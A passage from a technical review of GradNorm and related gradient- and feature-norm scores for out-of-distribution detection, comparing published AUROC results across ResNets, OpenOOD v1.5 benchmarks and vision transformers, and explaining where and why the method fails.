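With 1,000 classes, the flipped term, p_1² + … + p_C², ranges from 0.001 to 1, so it should strongly affect the product. Averaging the variances over classes instead of summing them would explain the match. The flipped term would then lie between 0.999 and 1 for every image. It would still rank images the same way on its own, but the product would be almost identical to U. If the variances were averaged, the 74.8% doesn't test the published formula and isn't evidence against cancellation.

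The best product, U times the energy score, beat GradNorm on all four OOD sets by 0.6 to 2.3 points of AUROC. Igoe and colleagues don't report FPR95, the metric on which GradNorm had its largest lead over energy, so we can't tell whether the product also beats GradNorm there. The product also isn't a safe default, because multiplying energy by U lowered the average on the six small-scale pairs from 91.0% to 89.6%.

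They then varied the norm of the features while leaving the output term alone, which the GradNorm paper's test of norms had not done. Among 48 combinations, energy times the L0.3 norm of h scored highest, at 91.7%. That is higher than the 90.1% Huang and Li had reported for MOS, which retrains the last layer. However, Igoe and colleagues picked the exponent on the test data, and they say the comparison isn't fair. A user who had to choose the exponent in advance should expect a lower score.

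Later work without gradients treats feature size differently. The curvature score of Park and colleagues starts from the matrix of second derivatives of the energy score with respect to the logits. The trace of this matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) is 1 − (p_1² + … + p_C²), which is also ExGrad's output term. Before applying the last layer, the method divides h by its length raised to the power α, rather than multiplying by feature size. The division makes large features push the softmax less towards certainty. Setting α = 0 leaves the features unchanged, and α = 1 scales them all to length 1.

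The best α depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 89.72% at α = 0 to 92.46% at α = 1. On ImageNet-200, which has 200 of the ImageNet classes, it fell from 87.81% to 62.23%, and an intermediate α gave the best value, 88.65%. Park and colleagues conclude that feature size is mostly noise on simple datasets and carries useful information on complex ones. The results for the products with U are consistent with this, since they helped on ImageNet and on average hurt on the small datasets. However, full normalization also shrinks the logits, which can make outputs nearly uniform, so the loss of feature size may not explain the whole drop in AUROC on ImageNet-200.

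### The BatchGrad test

Igoe and colleagues also tested Lee and AlRegib's explanation that unfamiliar images have large gradients because the network would have to learn new features. A network can fit a label on a single image without learning new features, so they designed a score, BatchGrad, that adds correctly labelled training images, one per class, to the loss on the test image. To fit all of these images at once, a network has to distinguish the test image from the known classes. BatchGrad is the L1 norm of this loss's gradient, averaged over the test image's possible labels as in ExGrad.

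Igoe and colleagues reject feature learning as the reason gradients work because the whole-network version did much worse than the last-layer version, with an average AUROC of 78.7% against 92.5%. If feature learning were the reason, the whole-network version should do better.

The results for individual pairs are less damaging:

| ID set | OOD set | Whole network | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
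| SVHN | MNIST | 84.3 | 85.1 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 94.7 | 92.2 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 97.4 | 97.5 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 95.0 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 50.5 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 50.2 | 92.1 |

The whole difference comes from the CIFAR-10 network. On the other four pairs, the two versions average 92.9% and 92.8%. Whole-network ExGrad scored about 92% on that CIFAR-10 network, so the network's early layers can't be useless. Something about the added training images must have ruined the score.

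The training images' gradients may have overwhelmed the test image's. If their combined gradient is larger than the test image's in every entry, the average L1 norm is the same for every test image, because the test image's own gradients average to zero under the network's probabilities. The AUROC would then be 50%. It isn't clear why this would happen only in the earlier layers of one network.

The design also makes this a weak test of the feature-learning explanation, which the four normal pairs do not support. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so if the same training images accompany every test image, they only add the same fixed vector to each test image's gradient. They would constrain what the network learns only over many training steps, and BatchGrad takes none.

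### Where the algebra stops

The claim that the gradient adds nothing is exactly true for the last layer, because every entry of that gradient is h_i × (p_k − t_k). For any norm or target, h and p are enough to compute the score.

Conversely, U times the energy score, which can be computed without a gradient, is also a gradient norm. If the loss is half the squared energy score, its gradient is the energy score times the gradient of the energy score. The last-layer L1 norm of the energy score's gradient is U, so the norm of the loss gradient is U times the energy score, as long as that score is positive. In the last layer, "gradient-based" and "gradient-free" can therefore describe the same arithmetic. Igoe and colleagues established that computing the gradient there is unnecessary.

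None of this applies to earlier layers, whose gradients depend on the layer's own input and on the error signal backpropagated through all later layers. For example, in a network with a single feature, h = x_1 + x_2, the inputs (3, 0) and (10, −7) both give h = 3, so they have the same output and the same last-layer gradient. The first layer's gradient is the error signal times the input, so its L1 norm is 17/3 (nearly six) times as large for the second input. A first-layer gradient norm can therefore separate these two inputs, which no function of h and p can do.

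Only experiments can show whether such differences track familiarity. Igoe and colleagues accept that gradients may contain useful information, but they claim that earlier methods had extracted none that couldn't be obtained more easily.

### The case for the earlier layers

*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks* (Wang and Ji, 2024) gives the best defense of gradient norms, and its argument doesn't rely on feature learning. Many different settings of the weights would fit the training data about equally well. These settings should give similar outputs on familiar inputs, and where their outputs differ, the training data don't determine the answer. A detector can approximate these other settings by adding a little random noise to the weights, then measure how far the output moves as a KL divergence.

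Wang and Ji prove that, for small noise, ExGrad times a constant is an upper bound on this movement. A bound says little about how images rank, but expanding the divergence to second order gives a closer link. If every weight receives independent Gaussian noise with variance σ², the average divergence is approximately

(σ²/2) × (p_1 × ‖∇ log p_1‖² + … + p_C × ‖∇ log p_C‖²)

with L2 norms. This is ExGrad with the squared L2 norm, so a whole-network gradient score has a clear meaning. It estimates how fragile the prediction is under small changes to all the weights.

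The experiments partly support this. On six pairs with MNIST, SVHN or CIFAR-10 as ID, ExGrad and direct weight noise had AUROCs within half a point of each other. With CIFAR-100 as ID, they differed by 29 points on one OOD set and 38 on the other. The paper's error bound justifies replacing the plausible alternatives with equal noise on every weight only when the number of training examples is far larger than the square of the number of weights, which is far from true in practice. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

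More directly relevant is a comparison of layers. Wang and Ji modify ExGrad by using squared L2 norms and weighting each class by the square root of its probability, so that unlikely classes count for more. They call this score REGrad. They then multiply each layer's contribution by a factor that grows exponentially towards the output, at a rate λ. When λ is zero all layers count equally, and when it is very large only the last layer matters. These are the AUROCs, in percent, with GradNorm's output term V for comparison:

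| ID set | OOD set | V alone | Last layer only | All layers equally | Weighted mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Omniglot | 97.70 | 97.71 | 97.80 | 98.01 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 98.04 | 97.70 | 98.42 | 98.51 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 89.72 | 88.21 | 90.22 | 90.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.04 | 89.87 | 89.64 | 90.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 89.96 | 90.65 | 90.15 | 90.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 50.35 | 86.74 | 81.43 | 87.32 |
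| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 41.67 | 76.93 | 78.95 | 79.01 |

The mix beat the last layer on all seven pairs, by 0.1 to 2.5 points, and also beat V on every pair. This is decent evidence that the norms of earlier layers contain extra information, and that a detector has to balance the layers to use it. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* gives a reason to expect this, at least for generative models. It found that the gradient norms of different layers were not strongly correlated, so adding them into one total loses information.

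The gains are small, though, and there are reasons to discount them. Wang and Ji chose λ separately for each ID dataset by performance on its tasks, although nearby values gave similar results. The last-layer version is also a weak baseline. It multiplies an uncertainty term by the squared size of the features, which can cause the same cancellation as in ExGrad, and a better function of h and p might close the gap. On CIFAR-100 the improvement over V is very large, but the last layer accounts for nearly all of it, and that part needs no backward pass.

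The full method also averages each gradient over the image and 100 noisy copies, which improved results by up to two more points. It took 76 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 2.5 seconds for V. The gap is exaggerated because the gradient methods ran one image at a time and the others ran in batches of 32.

The paper's comparison with GradNorm is invalid because Wang and Ji treat a large GradNorm score as a sign of an unfamiliar input, which is backwards. The tables therefore report AUROCs between 10.57% and 27.53% for GradNorm on these networks. With the correct sign, the same scores would have AUROCs between 72.47% and 89.43%.

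Larger gains have come from using the direction of the gradient. *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* takes the gradient of the energy score over the whole network and projects it onto the average gradient of each class, which reduces an ImageNet image to 1,000 numbers, one per class. A small linear classifier, trained on these numbers for 50,000 training images, then produces new logits. With ReAct, which caps unusually large activations before computing the energy score, the average FPR95 on a ResNet-50 was 23.03% using gradients and 30.70% using ordinary features.

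That gain comes entirely from one OOD set, Places, where the gradient version's FPR95 was 0.00%, against 33.48% for features. Averaged over the other three sets, gradients did slightly worse, at 30.7% against 29.8%. The perfect result on Places is hard to believe, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet classes in more than half of the Places images they inspected. A detector that rejects every Places image is probably detecting something other than unknown classes, such as how the images were processed.

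The results on two other convolutional networks are easier to believe. The gradient version's FPR95 on Places was 57.05% for a MobileNet-v2 and 39.03% for a DenseNet-121. Its average over the four sets was better than the feature version's by 4.6 points for the MobileNet and 2.8 points for the DenseNet. Unlike GradNorm, however, the method needs access to training data.

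## 2023 and after: retests on residual networks

From 2023, researchers tested GradNorm on networks its inventors had not chosen. It still did fairly well on ImageNet, but on a common CIFAR-10 network it was barely better than guessing. The main evidence comes from OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues that compares about 20 post-hoc detectors on the same networks and images.

### How OpenOOD v1.5 tests detectors

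Each ID dataset has fixed groups of OOD sets:

| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO has 5,879 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues selected by hand. The near-OOD images for CIFAR show objects, as the training images do, while the far-OOD images show digits, textures or scenes. It is harder to judge which images are close to ImageNet's training data because its 1,000 classes are so varied, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the OOD sets for ImageNet by how hard their images were to detect.

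Many detectors have settings to tune, and earlier papers often tuned them on the test images. OpenOOD v1.5 provides separate validation images. For CIFAR, these are 1,000 ID images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 categories that don't appear in the test set. GradNorm's published settings leave nothing to tune, so using separate images mainly prevents other detectors from gaining an unfair advantage over it.

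Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times for each ID dataset except ImageNet-1K, where they used a single ready-trained ResNet-50. These are the AUROCs in percent, with near-OOD first and far-OOD second:

| ID dataset | GradNorm | Maximum softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54.90 / 57.55 | 88.03 / 90.73 | 87.58 / 91.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.13 / 69.14 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 80.91 / 79.77 |
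| ImageNet-200 | 72.75 / 84.26 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 82.50 / 90.86 |
| ImageNet-1K | 72.96 / 90.25 | 76.02 / 85.23 | 75.89 / 89.47 |

GradNorm beat the two baselines only on ImageNet-1K's far-OOD sets, which most resemble the data in its original ImageNet test. It ranked sixth of 19 detectors on those sets and thirteenth on ImageNet-1K's near-OOD sets. On CIFAR-10, it ranked second from last on both the near-OOD and far-OOD sets. The standard deviation over the three training runs was 0.98 points for near-OOD and 3.22 for far-OOD, so an unlucky run can't explain the CIFAR-10 result.

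GradNorm did better than the maximum softmax probability in a harder version of the ImageNet-1K test, which Zhang and colleagues call full-spectrum detection. They added corrupted, stylised and newly collected pictures of the known classes to the ID images, and a good detector should accept these. GradNorm scored 62.70% against 60.79% on near-OOD, and 83.49% against 72.32% on far-OOD. Both methods scored lower than in the standard test, but GradNorm's scores fell by less.

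### Two very different results on CIFAR-10

Huang and colleagues had reported an average AUROC of 93.12% on CIFAR-10, compared with 57.55% for far-OOD in OpenOOD. Both tests used SVHN, Textures and Places365, plus a fourth dataset, which was LSUN crops in the original and MNIST in the retest.

That substitution can't account for the gap. Since the LSUN result was at most 100%, the three shared sets must have averaged at least 90.8% in the original test. If they had scored the same in the retest, the far-OOD average would have been at least 68.1%, even with an AUROC of 0% on MNIST.

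A second retest covers all four of the original sets. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a rival detector based on feature size. The 2023 supplement to *Block Selection Method* compares it with GradNorm on a ResNet-18 and on WRN28, a wide residual network with 28 layers. These are GradNorm's AUROCs in percent, averaged over five training runs:

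| OOD set | ResNet-18 | WRN28 |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 47.47 | 66.73 |
| LSUN crops | 46.70 | 79.59 |
| Places365 | 45.78 | 58.49 |
| Textures | 46.85 | 59.78 |
| Average of these four | 46.70 | 66.15 |

The ResNet-18 column looks odd because FPR95 was exactly 100.00% on every OOD set, and AUROC varied by less than two points between house numbers, scenes and textures. Other detectors varied far more on the same networks. A numerical or coding problem may have affected these scores, so they are weaker evidence than OpenOOD's. The WRN28 results vary more normally and are still about 27 points below the original average.

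CIFAR-10 itself isn't the cause either. GradNorm scored above 90% against both SVHN and MNIST on the CIFAR-10 network that Igoe and colleagues used, and both datasets are also in OpenOOD's far-OOD group. The remaining possible causes are the network, its training and the code that computes the score.

A standard ResNet-20, the type in the original test, has about 0.27 million weights and 64 features in its last layer, while a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and 512 features. Width is a plausible explanation, because Huang and colleagues had already found that GradNorm did worse on triple-width ImageNet networks. But in the supplement, the 640-feature WRN28 did better than the ResNet-18, so performance doesn't simply fall as width grows.

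Training lasted 100 epochs for the ResNet-20 and both sets of ResNet-18s. Both retests found poor results, though one lowered the learning rate smoothly and the other in three steps. Finding the cause would require changing only the network or only the training recipe, and no published experiment does this.

### What the score's formula implies

GradNorm is the feature term U times the output term V, and the formula suggests that U causes the CIFAR-10 failure. With ten classes, when one class has more than 90% of the probability, every other class has less than 10%. V then equals 2(p_max − 0.1), so it ranks these images in the same order as the maximum softmax probability. That baseline scored about 90% on the same OpenOOD networks, so V alone should do roughly as well.

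For these confident outputs, V lies between 1.6 and 1.8, so an unfamiliar image whose features add up to 13% more than a familiar image's will get the higher score, whatever their values of V. To bring the product down to 55–58%, U must either be larger for many unfamiliar images or vary so much for unrelated reasons that it obscures the differences in V. This is an inference from the formula, and it assumes that the benchmark's code is correct. Measuring U and V separately on the OpenOOD networks would test it.

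### Why familiar images usually have larger features

*Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Chai and colleagues, 2023) explains why U often works. Replacing each last-layer weight with +1 if it is positive and −1 otherwise gives a cruder classifier, whose score for a class is the sum of the features that support the class minus the sum of those that count against it. Training tends to switch on the features that support the correct class and switch off those that count against it. If every active feature supports the correct class, nothing is subtracted, and that class's score equals U. For example, with h = (2, 0, 1) and weight signs (+, −, +), both are 2 + 1 = 3.

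U is therefore a form of confidence, and it can fail in the same way as other forms. Park, Chai and colleagues prove that unfamiliar images have smaller features only if the crude classifier's confidence on them is low enough. If a network is overconfident on an unfamiliar image, multiplying V by U may not correct the mistake.

U also doesn't account for how many features are switched off. Suppose a familiar image activates 100 features with an average value of 1, and an unfamiliar one activates 300 with an average of 0.5. U is 100 for the first and 150 for the second, so it ranks them in the wrong order. Dividing U by the number of active features gives 1 and 0.5, the right order. Park, Chai and colleagues use this ratio as their score and call it the negative-aware norm. They found that familiar images activated fewer features than unfamiliar ones on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

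The correction mattered most on ImageNet. These are the average AUROCs in percent:

| Network | U alone | U divided by active features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.40 | 94.90 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | 57.99 | 92.32 |

The ImageNet network used supervised contrastive training, which pulls together the features of images in the same class, and the classification layer was added afterwards. U alone was nearly useless on this network, whereas Huang and colleagues had measured 74.65% with it on their own ImageNet network, using the same four OOD sources.

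The CIFAR-10 result is harder to reconcile with the retests. U alone averaged 92.40% on a ResNet-18, the architecture on which GradNorm fell to 55–58% in OpenOOD. That average covers a different mix of OOD sets, but it includes SVHN, CIFAR-100 and Places. A network with such an informative U should also have a good GradNorm score. If both measurements are right, two ResNet-18s with similar CIFAR-10 accuracy can have very different feature sizes on unfamiliar images.

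### What researchers measured inside the networks

Yu and colleagues found the problem that the formula suggests in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Unfamiliar images strongly activated the last block of layers, so their feature maps were about as large as those of familiar images. The block before it separated the two groups much better. House numbers from SVHN produced weak activations in every block except the last.

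Their detector chooses a block without using OOD data. It cuts each training image into a 3 × 3 grid, shuffles the pieces, and divides the feature-map norm of the original image by that of the shuffled one. A ratio above 1 means the block responds more strongly to intact objects. The detector uses the norm from the block with the highest ratio. In the ResNet-18, the average ratio was 1.11 for the second-last block and 0.97 for the last. With the second-last block, the detector reached an average AUROC of 94.36% on six OOD sets.

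Yu and colleagues also replaced the norm of the last feature map with the norm from the selected block, then applied the usual detectors. On the ResNet-18, this raised the energy score's AUROC from 94.10% to 96.69% and the maximum softmax probability's from 91.91% to 94.66%. This is good evidence that the norm of the last feature map was hurting detection. But the energy score did well on these networks even before the change, so a score that depends on feature norms can still work when those norms are unhelpful.

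The shuffled-image ratio doesn't predict where GradNorm fails. According to the supplement, the ratio was 1.28 in the last block of the WRN28, where GradNorm scored 66.75% on six OOD sets. It was 0.93 in the last block of PyTorch's ImageNet ResNet-50. OpenOOD also uses a pretrained PyTorch ResNet-50, and GradNorm scored 90.25% on far-OOD with that network.

One reason may be that the ratio measures size differently from U. Yu and colleagues take the L2 norm of each channel over all positions in the image, while U adds up features after the network has averaged them over those positions. Suppose one channel of a 4 × 4 map has the value 1 everywhere, and another has 16 at one position and 0 elsewhere. Both average 1 and contribute equally to U, but their L2 norms are 4 and 16. A block's feature maps can therefore have large norms on unfamiliar images without U being large.

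Yu and colleagues suggest batch normalization as a cause of the large norms. It rescales activations using averages from the training data, and unfamiliar images may have unusual activations that this rescaling can turn into large values. A residual block then adds its output to its input. To test the idea, they moved batch normalization to the start of each ResNet-18 block, before the convolution. This raised their detector's average AUROC from 94.36% to 95.92%, mostly because of gains on complex images such as scenes.

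The experiment only weakly supports batch normalization as an explanation for GradNorm's failure. It measured the selected block's norm, not U in the last layer, and the WRN28 already has the recommended order. GradNorm works fairly well on far-OOD images with the ImageNet ResNet-50, which has the original order.

### How much the training recipe matters

OpenOOD's full-spectrum results show how strongly GradNorm depends on training. All the networks in this comparison are ImageNet ResNet-50s, but they use different data augmentation, meaning different ways of altering the training images. These are the far-OOD AUROCs in percent for some of them:

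| Training | Maximum softmax | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.32 | 83.49 |
| AugMix | 74.62 | 81.29 |
| RandAugment | 72.07 | 76.08 |
| PixMix | 73.47 | 70.00 |

GradNorm's score varied by more than 13 points, while the maximum softmax probability's score varied by no more than about three. With PixMix, which mixes fractals and other patterns into the photographs, GradNorm lost its lead. Zhang and colleagues took some networks from the original augmentation papers, so the networks' training may also differ in other ways.

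A larger experiment in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) supports the same conclusion for post-hoc detectors in general. It covered 21 detectors, of which GradNorm was the only gradient method, and 56 ImageNet ResNet-50s trained with different recipes. No detector was best on all the networks. Average detection improved with classification accuracy up to the level of the original ResNet-50 recipe, then declined slightly for more accurate networks. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to strong regularization, such as mixing pairs of training images, which compresses the features and makes those of ID and OOD images overlap more. The decline was largest for detectors that rely on the network's output or on particular activation patterns. GradNorm relies on both, so one would expect it to be vulnerable.

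Pretraining can also affect the results. *GradPCA* compared two networks from BiT, the family Huang and colleagues used when they introduced GradNorm. One was trained directly on ImageNet-1k, and the other was first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k. The two had similar accuracy, but the ranking of detectors changed substantially between them, and every detector did worse on the pretrained network.

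Training can also make the length of the feature vector more useful for detection. Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Simple High Quality OoD Detection with L2 Normalization*, scaled every feature vector to the same length while training a ResNet, then removed this step at test time. The vector's length was then a good indicator of uncertainty, and a much better one than in a normally trained ResNet. GradNorm might benefit from the same change, but it would then need a classifier trained this way instead of working with any trained classifier.

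Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, offer a possible explanation for these differences. They measured neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained network to give all images in a class nearly the same features and to space the classes evenly. Gradient-based scores and scores that model the overall shape of the feature data did relatively well on networks with weaker collapse, while scores based on class centres or decision boundaries did relatively well on networks with stronger collapse.

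This might explain the CIFAR-10 conflict, because a small ResNet-20 has less capacity to fit the training images closely and may collapse less than a ResNet-18. This is a guess, because the only convolutional networks Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested were VGG-13 and ResNet-18. Measuring collapse requires only training data, and the measurements can help in choosing a detector. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a model on VGG-13 networks to choose detectors from collapse measurements, then applied it to ResNet-18s. The performance gap between the best detector on the model's shortlist and the best available detector was 55–80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed choice.

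### GradNorm against current detectors

By 2026, the strongest post-hoc detectors were clearly ahead of GradNorm on standard residual networks. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced a detector called VNS and tested it on OpenOOD's own ResNet-18s and on an ImageNet ResNet-50. VNS measures how much an image would add to the diversity of each class's training features. GradNorm isn't among their 11 baselines, but its OpenOOD results can be averaged over the same OOD sets. The resulting AUROCs, in percent, are:

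| ID dataset and network | GradNorm | Maximum softmax | VNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 56.67 | 89.83 | 93.13 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 69.47 | 78.60 | 82.29 |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 83.33 | 81.55 | 89.26 |

VNS scales every feature vector to length 1 before comparing it with the training data, so it discards the feature size that GradNorm depends on. It still uses the softmax probabilities to weight the classes.

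GradNorm still has the advantage of needing no training data, but VNS needs little. On ImageNet, VNS did about as well with 1% of the training images as with all of them. On the ResNet-50, VNS took 0.78 milliseconds per image, including the forward pass, compared with 0.59 for GEN, a score computed from the softmax output alone.

Detectors that need no stored training data have also outperformed GradNorm. ASH, which removes the smaller activations and rescales the rest before computing the energy score, reached 78.17% on near-OOD and 95.74% on far-OOD in OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K test, both more than five points above GradNorm. Like GradNorm, ASH does much worse on CIFAR-10, with 75.27% on near-OOD and 78.49% on far-OOD.

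High scores on these ImageNet sets may not carry over to harder ones. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) builds an OOD test from images in ImageNet's own validation set. Of the 21 post-hoc detectors tested, the weakest group was those that reshape activations or weights, the family ASH belongs to. Versions of the Mahalanobis score were the best or within 2.3 points of the best on every network. The lowest FPR95 for any detector on any network was 64.4%.

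Some recent tables that include GradNorm add no new evidence about it. *BootOOD* (2025) lists GradNorm's ImageNet-200 AUROCs as 72.75% and 84.26%, the same averages as in OpenOOD v1.5. The averages for ODIN and ReAct also match to two decimal places, so the averages are probably copied, although the listed standard deviations differ.

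## 2023 to 2026: reversed rankings on vision transformers

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm only on convolutional networks. On the two vision transformers that later benchmarks use most, it tends to score unfamiliar images higher than familiar ones, the reverse of the intended ranking. It works well on some other transformers, including ones with the same architecture, so the architecture alone can't be the cause.

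### What a vision transformer feeds to its last layer

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through layers in which they exchange information. ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels and adds one extra vector, the class token, which collects information about the whole image. After the last layer, the network applies layer normalization to every vector and uses the normalized class token as the feature vector h. Swin-T has no class token. It starts with patches of 4 × 4 pixels, exchanges information only within local windows, and merges neighbouring patches until a 7 × 7 grid is left. It then normalizes each of these 49 vectors and averages the results to get h.

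The transformers in OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, come from the TorchVision model library, which uses this order of steps. In both models, h has 768 entries. These entries can be negative, unlike a standard ResNet's features, and an entry of −2 adds as much to the feature term U as an entry of 2.

### The reversed results

The most detailed results come from Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, who compared their own detector with GradNorm and others on OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K test sets. These are the AUROCs in percent, with the maximum softmax probability (MSP) for comparison:

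| OOD set | ViT-B/16, GradNorm | ViT-B/16, MSP | Swin-T, GradNorm | Swin-T, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 42.96 | 68.94 | 50.43 | 71.75 |
| NINCO | 64.40 | 78.11 | 45.01 | 81.69 |
| Near-OOD average | 53.68 | 73.53 | 47.72 | 76.72 |
| iNaturalist | 42.42 | 88.19 | 38.28 | 89.84 |
| Textures | 44.99 | 85.06 | 34.75 | 83.27 |
| OpenImage-O | 37.82 | 84.87 | 34.00 | 85.81 |
| Far-OOD average | 41.74 | 86.04 | 35.68 | 86.31 |

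The summary table in *Sparsity as a Key* gives 89.65% for MSP on Swin-T's far-OOD sets, but the three individual results average 86.31%.

The 64.40% for GradNorm on NINCO is almost certainly a mistake. Someone probably reversed the sign of the score for this one result, which would turn 35.60% into 64.40%. *GROOD* (ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues, 2023) reports a near-OOD average of 39.28% for GradNorm on ViT-B/16, which is exactly the average of 35.60% and the 42.96% for SSB-hard. With 64.40%, the average would be 53.68%. *Prototype-based Optimal Transport for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists 35.63% for NINCO and agrees with Oh and colleagues to within about 0.3 points on the other four sets. With the correction, GradNorm ranks inputs in reverse on all five OOD sets with ViT-B/16. With Swin-T, it does so on four of the five.

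An AUROC of 35.68% means that the far-OOD image scores higher than the ID image in about 64% of pairs. Flipping the score's sign would raise the far-OOD average to 64.32% on Swin-T and 58.26% on ViT-B/16, both more than 20 points below MSP. A user would also have to know beforehand that the sign needed flipping, because the same flip on OpenOOD's ResNet-50 would lower the far-OOD AUROC from 90.25% to 9.75%.

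### What layer normalization does to the feature term

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned shift, which are the same for every image. Before the scale and shift, the squares of the 768 entries add up to almost exactly 768, so every class token has an L2 length of about √768, or 27.7.

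Layer normalization removes the overall strength of the response. For example, the vectors (10, −10, 10, −10) and (1, −1, 1, −1) both become (1, −1, 1, −1). On the networks where GradNorm works, unfamiliar images often produce weaker features and so a smaller U. Layer normalization scales a weak response back up to the standard length, so U no longer reflects the weakness.

The L1 norm can still vary, because it depends on how evenly the activity is spread. The vectors (1, −1, 1, −1) and (√2, −√2, 0, 0) both have an L2 length of 2, but their L1 norms are 4 and 2.83. With 768 entries, the L1 norm can be anywhere from 39, when only two entries are nonzero, to 768, when all entries are equally large. It is about 613 if the entries follow a normal distribution, and about 543 if they follow a Laplace distribution, which has more values near zero and more extreme values.

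A difference of this size can decide the ranking. Suppose a familiar image has the more concentrated features and V = 1.80, and an unfamiliar image has the bell-shaped features and V = 1.65. Their scores are about 977 and 1,011, so the detector ranks the unfamiliar image as more familiar even though its output is closer to uniform. The learned scale and shift make the comparison less simple, because features with a large scale count for more and the final length is no longer exactly fixed.

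GradNorm would therefore rank inputs in reverse if familiar images concentrated their activity in fewer features. This seems plausible because training might produce features that respond strongly to particular classes. But this explanation is inferred from the formula, and the published GradNorm results for these two transformers give only the product of U and V, not their separate values.

The nearest measurement comes from the detector by Oh and colleagues, who trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each class token using 128 active units out of 7,680. They averaged the units' activity over ID images in a class and ranked the units from strongest to weakest. They then plotted the activity for OOD images that the classifier had assigned to that class, keeping the units in the same order. Activity peaked sharply on the leading units for ID images and was flatter for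 OOD images.

This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it. Each OOD image might concentrate its activity just as strongly on different units, and the profile would still look flat because the units are ordered using the class's own images. Averaging over many different OOD images flattens it further. The autoencoder's units are also not the 768 features that go into U. A direct test would compare the L1 norm of h on ID and OOD images, which takes only a forward pass.

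On Swin-T, averaging also makes U larger when different parts of the image produce similar features. The average of the 49 normalized vectors would have length 27.7 if they were identical, but only 27.7/7, or about 4, if they were all at right angles to one another. A texture looks much the same everywhere, so this could explain why Swin-T gives Textures such high scores. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking is just as badly reversed on OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs (34.00%, against 34.75% on Textures).

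### Transformers on which GradNorm works

If layer normalization by itself caused the reversal, GradNorm should fail on every ViT-B/16. It doesn't. *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) tested a ViT-B/16 that had first trained on ImageNet-21k and then on ImageNet-1k. GradNorm had an AUROC of 86.07%. Oh and colleagues also fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-21k pretraining on CIFAR-100, and GradNorm did well there too:

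| Network | Pretraining | ID classes | GradNorm AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | ImageNet-1k | 39.28 near, 41.74 far |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | ImageNet-1k | 86.07 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | CIFAR-100 | 86.57 near, 88.84 far |
| RegNet-Y/16GF | ImageNet-21k | ImageNet-1k | 61.02 |
| MobileNet | none | ImageNet-1k | 64.50 |
| ResNet-50 | none | ImageNet-1k | 91.87 |

The rows with a single figure come from *Nearest Neighbor Guidance*, whose OOD sets include the SUN and Places scenes, so small differences between those rows and the others mean little. The gap between about 40% and 86% on the same architecture is probably too large to result from the choice of OOD sets.

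On CIFAR-100, GradNorm had the highest far-OOD average of the 16 detectors compared, slightly ahead of ReAct (88.50%) and well ahead of MSP (82.62%). It scored 91.47% on SVHN, 88.41% on Places365 and 86.65% on Textures. On near-OOD it beat MSP by almost four points. The smaller number of classes may explain part of this performance, because it makes V somewhat more sensitive to how the network divides its probability.

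Pretraining on more data isn't enough to make GradNorm work. GradNorm reached only 61.02% on RegNet, a convolutional network with the same kind of pretraining. Pretrained and unpretrained models may also differ in augmentation and training schedule, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the extra data. A user can't choose the sign of the score from the architecture alone, because flipping it would help on TorchVision's ViT-B/16 but would reduce 86.07% to 13.93% on the pretrained ViT-B/16.

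DINOv2, a family of transformers that learn image features without class labels, would be a useful further test. Oh and colleagues applied only their own detector to it and reported AUROCs of 83.23% for near-OOD and 95.16% for far-OOD. These results show that DINOv2's features separate familiar from unfamiliar images well, but they don't show whether GradNorm would work well with those features.

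### What the training recipe does to the output term

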